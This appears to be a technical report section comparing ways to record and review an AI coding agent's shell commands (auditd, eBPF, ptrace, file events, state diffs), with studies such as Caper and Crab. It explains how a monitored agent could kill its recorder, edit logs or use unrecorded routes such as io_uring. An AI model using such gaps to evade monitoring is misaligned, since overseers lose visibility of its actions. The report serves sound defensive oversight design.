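Endpoint Security is the closest counterpart on macOS to a Linux system-call recorder. A program that uses it needs administrator rights and the user's approval for Full Disk Access. It also needs an entitlement, a permission in its code signature that developers must request from Apple. This makes an open-source harness harder to distribute, because users who compile it themselves don't get the entitlement.

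Since macOS 13, Apple has included `eslogger`, a command that prints Endpoint Security events. A harness can run it without an entitlement of its own, but still needs administrator rights and the user's approval. Apple doesn't treat the output as a stable programming interface, so an update could break the recorder. Endpoint Security doesn't report internet connections. Apple has a separate framework for those, Network Extension, which requires its own entitlement.

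### Windows and WSL2

For native Windows programs, a harness can use ReadDirectoryChangesW on any directory it has permission to list. Reading the NTFS change journal normally requires administrator rights, because the reader has to open the whole volume.

Event Tracing for Windows (ETW), a logging system built into Windows, can report process starts, file operations and network connections. Administrators and members of the Performance Log Users group can start ordinary tracing sessions, but only an administrator or a system service can start the main kernel session. Unlike Endpoint Security, ETW doesn't require the developer to get an entitlement for these events. A Windows port would still need a new recorder, because ETW's events and interfaces differ from those of auditd and Linux eBPF.

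WSL2, the second version of Windows Subsystem for Linux, runs a Linux kernel from Microsoft in a lightweight virtual machine, where the user can act as administrator. As with a microVM, the kernel's build options determine whether auditd, eBPF and fanotify work, but WSL2 users can substitute a kernel they built themselves.

If a Linux command in WSL2 starts a Windows program, the program runs under Windows, so a recorder inside WSL2 captures only the launch. inotify also misses changes that Windows programs make to files on Windows drives, which WSL2 mounts under paths such as `/mnt/c`.

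### The security cost of a privileged recorder

The rights that let a recorder observe commands also give it access to much more of the machine. AgentLoupe, for example, can read an agent's messages before they are encrypted. An attacker who took control of such a recorder could read other programs' secrets in the same way. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` is broader still, and the Linux manual says it could plausibly be called "the new root". On Linux 5.8 or later, an eBPF recorder should hold the two narrower capabilities instead.

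Access to eBPF also exposes more kernel code to attack. Mondoo's *UBUNTU CVE 2026 64192* describes a flaw in kernels that include the eBPF security module but don't start it, which is Ubuntu's default. A privileged eBPF user could make the kernel use the wrong location in a file's security data. The fix stops the kernel from creating the type of eBPF map involved.

The agent's commands shouldn't have the recorder's privileges, because they could then turn recording off. Even without special privileges, a command that runs under the recorder's account can kill the recorder or edit its log. An intruder who kills the recorder could also erase every record still in memory. To measure how many records were at risk, Sekar and colleagues stopped benchmarks at random moments and counted the records that reached the log afterwards. The averages were about 52,000 to 70,000 for sysdig, 79,000 to 88,000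 for auditd and 280,000 to 435,000 for CamFlow.

eAudit reduces this number by a factor of about 100. For records that have left memory, its developers recommend storage on a protected remote machine.

A safer design runs the privileged part of the recorder as a small service under a separate account. The harness can have the service mark the start and end of each command, but the agent can't stop the service or change its log. The agent shouldn't be able to read the raw log either, because command lines can contain passwords and access tokens.

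This separation fails if the agent can use `sudo` freely or access Docker's control socket, which lets it start a container with full rights over the host. For a containerized agent, the recorder should run on the host. If the agent is an administrator inside a microVM, only records that have already left the microVM are safe.

ptrace involves a trade-off. A tracer needs no special rights when it runs under the same account as the command, but the command can then kill it. A tracer under a separate account is harder to kill but needs `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`.

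### The six settings compared

The container row assumes Docker's default settings. Windows has two rows because recording in WSL2 follows Linux rules.

| Setting | auditd | eBPF | ptrace | File-event APIs | State diffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux laptop with administrator rights | Works; Ubuntu needs the package | Works; LSM programs on Ubuntu need a boot setting | Works if Yama is absent or set to 0 or 1; needs a capability at 2 | inotify works; full fanotify needs administrator rights | Scans and Git work; overlays need administrator rights or a user namespace |
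| Unprivileged container | Unavailable inside; can run on the host | Unavailable inside; can run on the host | Works on Linux 4.8 or later | inotify works; fanotify needs a changed filter | Scans and Git work; overlays need changed settings |
| Hosted CI or cloud sandbox | Needs installing in a virtual machine with `sudo`; unavailable in a container | Works in a virtual machine with `sudo`, usually without LSM programs on Ubuntu; unavailable in a container | Usually works | inotify usually works; full fanotify needs `sudo` | Scans and Git work |
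| MicroVM | Depends on the kernel's build options | Depends on the kernel's build options | Usually works | inotify usually works; fanotify depends on the build options | Scans and Git work; the host can compare disk snapshots |
| macOS | Unavailable; Endpoint Security is the nearest counterpart | Unavailable; Endpoint Security is the nearest counterpart | Can't stop at system calls | FSEvents works | Scans and Git work |
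| Windows, native programs | Unavailable; ETW is the nearest counterpart | No equivalent to the Linux recorders; ETW is the nearest counterpart | Unavailable | ReadDirectoryChangesW works; the change journal normally needs administrator rights | Scans and Git work |
| Windows with WSL2, Linux programs | Depends on the kernel's build options | Depends on the kernel's build options | Usually works | inotify works on Linux files; fanotify depends on the build options | Scans and Git work; overlays depend on the build options |

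## Which combinations give a complete enough record

Suppose an agent on a Linux laptop runs `npm install && npm test` in a JavaScript project with 2,000 source files. `.gitignore` excludes the `node_modules` folder, which doesn't exist yet. The command has these effects:

1. npm connects to the package registry and downloads archives.
2. It saves them in its cache, `~/.npm`, outside the project.
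3. It unpacks them into 48,000 files in `node_modules` and rewrites `package-lock.json`.
4. npm and the tests create temporary files in `/tmp` and delete them.
5. One package's installation script reads `.env`, where the project keeps its passwords, and connects to an unknown server.
6. The tests run `docker run`, which asks the Docker daemon to start a database in a container. The database stores its files in a project folder.

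The table assumes every recorder has the permissions it needs and loses no events. auditd and the eBPF recorder log the relevant system calls of all processes, while ptrace follows the command's process tree. The file-event reader uses fanotify to watch the whole disk, and the state diff compares the whole disk, including ignored files. "With cause" means the record links the effect to a process the command started.

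| Effect | auditd | eBPF | ptrace | File events | State diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile rewritten | With cause | With cause | With cause | Without cause | Without cause |
| Dependency folder filled | With cause | With cause | With cause | Without cause | Without cause |
| Cache written outside the project | With cause | With cause | With cause | Without cause | Without cause |
| Temporary files created and deleted | With cause | With cause | With cause | Without cause | Missed |
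| `.env` read | With cause | With cause | With cause | Without cause | Missed |
| Network connections | With cause | With cause | With cause | Missed | Missed |
| Request to the Docker daemon | With cause, but not its contents | With cause | With cause | Missed | Missed |
| Database files written by the container | Without cause | Without cause | Missed | Without cause | Without cause |

fanotify's events include process IDs, but linking those to the command requires a separate log of process starts. The Docker request, which a tracer or a suitably written eBPF program can copy, names the project folder that the container may write to.

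The container's own writes are harder to attribute because its processes descend from Docker's services, not from the agent's shell. AgentLoupe's labels might restore the link, but Bao and colleagues tested them on a scheduled job and a poisoned instruction file, not on Docker. A daemon that serves several programs could also pass one command's label to another program's work.

Many harnesses use narrower settings than the table assumes. A Git-based diff, such as the one Bui built into OpenDev, would leave out the dependency folder and the cache.

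### Matching the diff against the events

A harness that keeps both a diff and an event log can compare them path by path.

| In the diff | In the event log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A lasting change |
| Yes | No | A dropped event, a coverage gap, or a write by a program that the recorder doesn't follow |
| No | Yes | A temporary file, a reversed change, or a path outside the diff's range |
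| No | No | No change, or a change that both records missed |

When a path has changed but the recorder has no event for it, the harness can often narrow down the reason. If the recorder's drop counter rose during the command, a lost event is likely. If it didn't, the program may have used a route that the recorder doesn't cover, such as io_uring. If the recorder follows only the command's process tree, a program outside the tree may have made the change. In the example, strace would log nothing for the database files, but it would log the request that gave the container access to their folder.

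Comparing the log with a state diff can also show whether a recorder logs enough system calls to capture lasting file changes, but not whether it logs enough to capture reads or connections. Houssel and colleagues found that none of the tools they reviewed had been checked to see whether the system calls they log are enough for a complete record.

An event log can record temporary changes that a state diff misses. For example, a build script might switch a setting to debug mode, compile the program and switch the setting back. The settings file is the same before and after, so only the event log shows that the program was compiled with a different setting.

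The harness has to follow renames when it matches paths in the log to paths in the diff. Many programs save a file by writing a temporary one and renaming it, so the log contains writes to `settings.json.tmp` and the diff contains a change to `settings.json`. Without the rename event, one save looks like two unrelated mismatches.

How much event loss the comparison exposes depends on the number of events per file. Suppose a recorder loses each event independently with probability *L*, and each new file produces *m* events. The file has no event at all only if the recorder loses all *m*, so

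share of new files without any event = *L*<sup>*m*</sup>

With a 10% loss and three events per file, this share is 0.1%, or 48 of the 48,000 dependency files. Real losses come in bursts, which are easier to detect. If a burst removed every event for 3% of the installation, 1,440 files would have no event. That would suggest that the log also lacks about 3% of the temporary files from the same period, though the harness couldn't identify them.

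Some effects leave no trace in either record. If the recorder drops the events of a temporary file, nothing shows that the file existed. Likewise, nothing shows that a program read a secret through io_uring if the recorder doesn't cover that interface. Neither record shows what a remote server did with a request, and a log of connections doesn't show what data an encrypted connection carried.

### Caper: a trace for reads, a diff for changes

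Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, combine ptrace with a state diff. Their system, Caper, decides whether an agent's shell command may take effect, and it does so after running the command:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's Docker container and scans the project.
2. It runs the command under `strace -f` with the network disabled and holds back the output.
3. It scans the project again and takes the lasting file changes from the comparison. For small text files, it includes the changed lines.
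4. From the trace, it takes reads of secrets, connection attempts and output. For output and network traffic, it also lists files that the same process read earlier.
5. A language model compares this report with the user's request. If it allows the command, the container keeps the changes and the agent receives the output. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

The median trace was 62.5 KB and Caper's median report was 0.9 KB. In one case, an agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, which came with the project and appeared to check its dependencies. The script read `.env`, printed 165 bytes and tried to reach outside servers. It changed no files, so a diff would have been empty. Caper reduced the 165 KB trace to a 3.4 KB report, and the model blocked the command.

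The system adds about half a second to each allowed command. The steps had these median times:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Taking the snapshot | 347 ms |
| Scanning the project before the command | 68 ms |
| Scanning it afterwards | 66 ms |
| Delay caused by tracing | 14 ms |
| Removing the snapshot | 15 ms |
| Total | 510 ms |

This total excludes the command's normal running time and the model's decision, which took a median of 3.2 seconds. A blocked command adds about 1.5 seconds, because restoring the container takes nearly a second.

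A harness that only keeps a record doesn't need the snapshot. The two scans and the tracing add 148 milliseconds per shell call, or 2.5 seconds over a session with 17 calls, compared with 8.7 seconds for all five steps. But these measurements come from short commands in small projects. With tracing, the median command took 81 milliseconds and 95% finished within 832 milliseconds. A scan of 50,000 files would take longer than 68 milliseconds, and strace can triple the time of a long compile.

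### Crab: events that decide when to take a snapshot

*Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) saves the state of agent sandboxes so that they can resume after a crash. It uses eBPF to find the turns (each one model response and the tool calls it requests) that changed something, because saving everything after every turn would be slow and mostly unnecessary.

Crab uses an eBPF program on the host to log file creations, writes, renames and deletions by processes in the sandbox. At the end of a turn, it works out which files and processes have changed since the last checkpoint. If only files changed, it takes a ZFS snapshot. If running processes changed too, it also saves their memory, which takes much longer. Crab does this work while the agent waits for the model's next response.

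In tests on a 128-core server, Crab skipped the checkpoint in 87% of Claude Code's turns and in 70% and 75% of turns with two other agents. ZFS snapshots took at most about 22 milliseconds. With one crash and recovery per task, tasks took at most 1.9% longer than with no crashes or checkpoints.

Skipping a snapshot is safe only if the events are reliable. Of 2,063 turns labelled by hand, 575 had changed files, and Crab detected all 575. It also flagged 34 turns in which a command had written a file and then deleted it. These turns had an event but no difference in the final state, and each added only an unnecessary snapshot.

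The eBPF program could have missed some events and still had a perfect detection rate. When a turn writes a hundred files, one recorded event is enough to trigger a snapshot, which then includes all hundred. Events can therefore be a good trigger for a diff even when they would make an incomplete log. With no misses in 575 turns, the true miss rate per turn is probably below about 0.5%.

Command text would be a much weaker trigger, because only 5.3% of the 12,483 shell commands in the researchers' traces used redirection, the clearest sign in shell syntax that a command writes a file.

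Zhong and colleagues point out that Crab makes a session recoverable but gives the user no record of which files each command changed. A harness could get that record by comparing consecutive ZFS snapshots, but Dong and colleagues note that ZFS needs its own storage setup.

### Complete enough for what?

Undoing a command, reviewing a session and investigating an incident need different records.

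To undo changes, a harness needs a record of every lasting change and the earlier contents of each modified or deleted file. It doesn't need a record of reads or temporary files. In the example, it would restore the old lockfile and delete the new dependency and cache files. Restoring files under a running database could corrupt it, so the harness has to stop the container first. The record therefore has to show that the command started a container.

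Crab tested restoring only the conversation and the files after a crash. All tasks still succeeded on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing projects. On Terminal-Bench, whose command-line tasks often depend on background processes, only 28% succeeded with one agent and 42% with another. A record of file changes is therefore usually enough to undo ordinary code edits, but not to restore a development environment with running services.

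No local record can undo everything. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines ways to save and restore an agent's state, including snapshots of files, memory and running services, and finds that none of them covers external state. If the installation script has sent a password to a server, the user has to replace the password.

A reviewer needs a short record. For the example, it could list the changed lines in the lockfile, one entry for the 48,000 new dependency files, the read of `.env`, the connection to the unknown server and the new container. Each entry should name the command responsible. Leaving out a few temporary files does little harm here, but thousands of irrelevant entries would hide the important ones.

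The reviewer also has to know what the record leaves out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends separating evidence that a policy withheld from evidence that the system never captured. A report might deliberately hide the passwords in `.env`, while a harness without a network recorder has no list of connections. If both appear as blanks, a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the command made no connections. Caper's reports include counts of observed and omitted events, and its instructions tell the model not to treat a missing network event as proof of safety.

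An investigator needs a more detailed record to find out whether the script leaked the passwords. It must show which process read `.env`, whether that process connected to the server before or after the read, and whether it passed the data to another process. It should also cover temporary files, because a thief may copy the passwords into one. The record also needs counts of dropped events and must be stored where the agent can't edit it.

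Effects that appear later need links through files. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe an eBPF recorder that marks everything an agent's work may have influenced:

- A new process inherits its parent's mark.
- A marked process marks any regular file it writes.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- A marked process marks its parent when it exits.

If the installation script adds a line to the user's shell configuration, the next terminal that reads the file is marked, even a week later. But the marks can spread too far. If the user's editor opens the new lockfile, the editor and every file it saves afterwards are marked too. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new label with each independent prompt. The overhead was 0.2% to 3.5% of total running time on the tested workloads, but Bao and colleagues haven't yet measured how many links AgentLoupe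 misses or wrongly adds.

### Four pairs

All four pairs below can support undo if the diff covers the whole disk and keeps the earlier contents. They differ mainly in what their events add for review and investigation. The table uses the `npm install` example and measurements from earlier in this report.

| Diff combined with | Added time | Event loss | What the events add | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
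| ptrace | At least 7 seconds for the installation | None while the tracer runs | Reads, connections, temporary files and causes within the process tree | No special rights; can break `sudo` and some tests |
| eBPF | About 12% more processor time on file-heavy work with eAudit | With eAudit, none in two studies and up to 4.9% in a third; 90% or more with several other tools | The same, plus activity outside the process tree | Administrator rights and a suitable Linux kernel |
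| File events | Probably little, but no controlled measurements | Overflows possible, with a warning | Temporary files and, on Linux, reads; weak causes | Easiest, with versions for all three operating systems |
| Narrow auditd rules | Probably little if few events match | Little if few events match | Process starts, connections and chosen reads, with causes | Administrator rights; can conflict with other audit rules |

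The ptrace estimate assumes that each new file needs five stopped calls. At 31.2 microseconds per call, 48,000 files add 7.5 seconds. Without a filter, ten calls per file would add 15 seconds. The test run would add more time in either case. The diff covers the database files, which ptrace can't observe. Ptrace with a diff suits reviews of short commands and is the only combination that records connections without administrator rights. It is weaker for investigations because an ordinary tracer runs under the same account as the command, so the command could kill the tracer.

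Combining eBPF with state diffing comes closest to what an investigator needs, provided that the recorder is as reliable as eAudit and runs under a separate account. eBPF can record long test runs without stopping each call. At eAudit's average of 17 bytes per record, ten calls for each of the 48,000 files would take up about 8 MB. If the buffer overflows, the diff still lists the files that remain after the run and shows roughly how serious the loss was. The diff can't recover a lost read or connection, so the recorder should give these events their own buffer.

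File events add less to a state diff than the other methods do. At three events per file, the installation produces 144,000 events, almost nine times the capacity of a 16,384-event queue. If the program reading the queue falls behind and events are lost, the diff still shows the lasting changes but not the temporary files. fanotify could show that a process read `.env`, but not the network connection it then made. File events and a diff together are enough for undo and a basic review of file changes. The best use of file events may be to tell the harness when a new diff is necessary, which is how Crab uses eBPF.

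Narrow auditd rules leave file changes to the diff and log only what the diff can't show. They would cover process starts, outgoing connections and reads of a few secret files, for instance:

`auditctl -a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F path=/home/ana/project/.env -F perm=r -F key=secret`

Logging every file creation in the installation would produce about 288,000 audit records, at six per file. The narrow rules would instead produce about 4,800, or one-sixtieth as many, if the command starts 500 processes and makes 300 connections. No study in this report measured such a setup, and the kernel still checks every system call against the rules. The main risk is an incomplete list of secrets. If the script reads a key that no rule names, the log will include the connection but not the read. This pair could still support a useful review and give an investigator a good start, but it would not record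 temporary files or the order of file changes.

### Is a diff enough on its own?

A whole-disk diff loses no events, works on every platform and reports the most common kinds of damage. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, writes and deletions made up 83% of the harm. For a user who only wants to undo mistakes, a diff that keeps old contents is nearly enough.

The remaining 17% were leaks, which is a serious gap for a review. A diff limited to the project would do much worse, since 42% of the reports involved harm outside it. A user who learns of a leak from the record can replace the password before someone uses it, even though the leak can't be reversed.

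A test of Caper gives more direct evidence. Caper's developers compared it with a version of YoloFS that showed the agent its file changes after each command. They ran both systems inside Claude Code on 682 tasks from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that gives agents reasonable requests in projects with hidden hazards. *SABER* evaluates each run using its events, state changes and conversation together. On tasks that could leak information, harm occurred in 23.9% of runs with the YoloFS version and 2.2% with Caper.

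The difference is partly due to how commands were reviewed. Caper had a separate model judge each command before its effects became permanent, whereas YoloFS left the agent to notice and undo them. But the extra evidence also mattered, because a list of changed files can't reveal a read that changed no files.

### Does full tracing make diffs unnecessary?

In principle, a harness could work out the diff by replaying a complete log of operations, but the log would have to include the data that programs write. Recorders such as eAudit don't log that data, and storing it would add about 480 MB for the dependency folder alone. Storing the written data still wouldn't allow an undo, because when a program empties a file, the old text is gone by the time the operation is logged.

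A single lost event can also make replay wrong about many files. If the recorder misses the rename of `build-tmp` to `build`, for example, the replayed state puts every file in that folder under the wrong path. A diff made afterwards shows the correct paths even if the recorder lost events.

Caper's results support keeping the diff. Although Caper has a full system-call trace, it uses a before-and-after comparison to identify lasting changes. In a second test, 102 tasks each contained a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. When Wu and colleagues removed the changed lines from Caper's reports, the number of harmful outcomes rose from 8 to 14. The increase came entirely from overwritten files, where harmful outcomes rose from 3 to 10. A deleted file's name often reveals the damage, but an overwritten file looks like any other edited file until someone reads the new contents. Each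 task ran only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The best counterexample is YoloFS, a filesystem that handles every change itself and writes both the data and a journal. Each journal entry includes where the file's previous contents are stored, so YoloFS can calculate a command's net changes from that command's entries alone, without a separate diff or a disk scan. Besides changes, the journal records only accesses that YoloFS blocks or asks the user about. If a rule already allows programs to read `.env`, the journal contains no trace of the read, and it never includes network connections.
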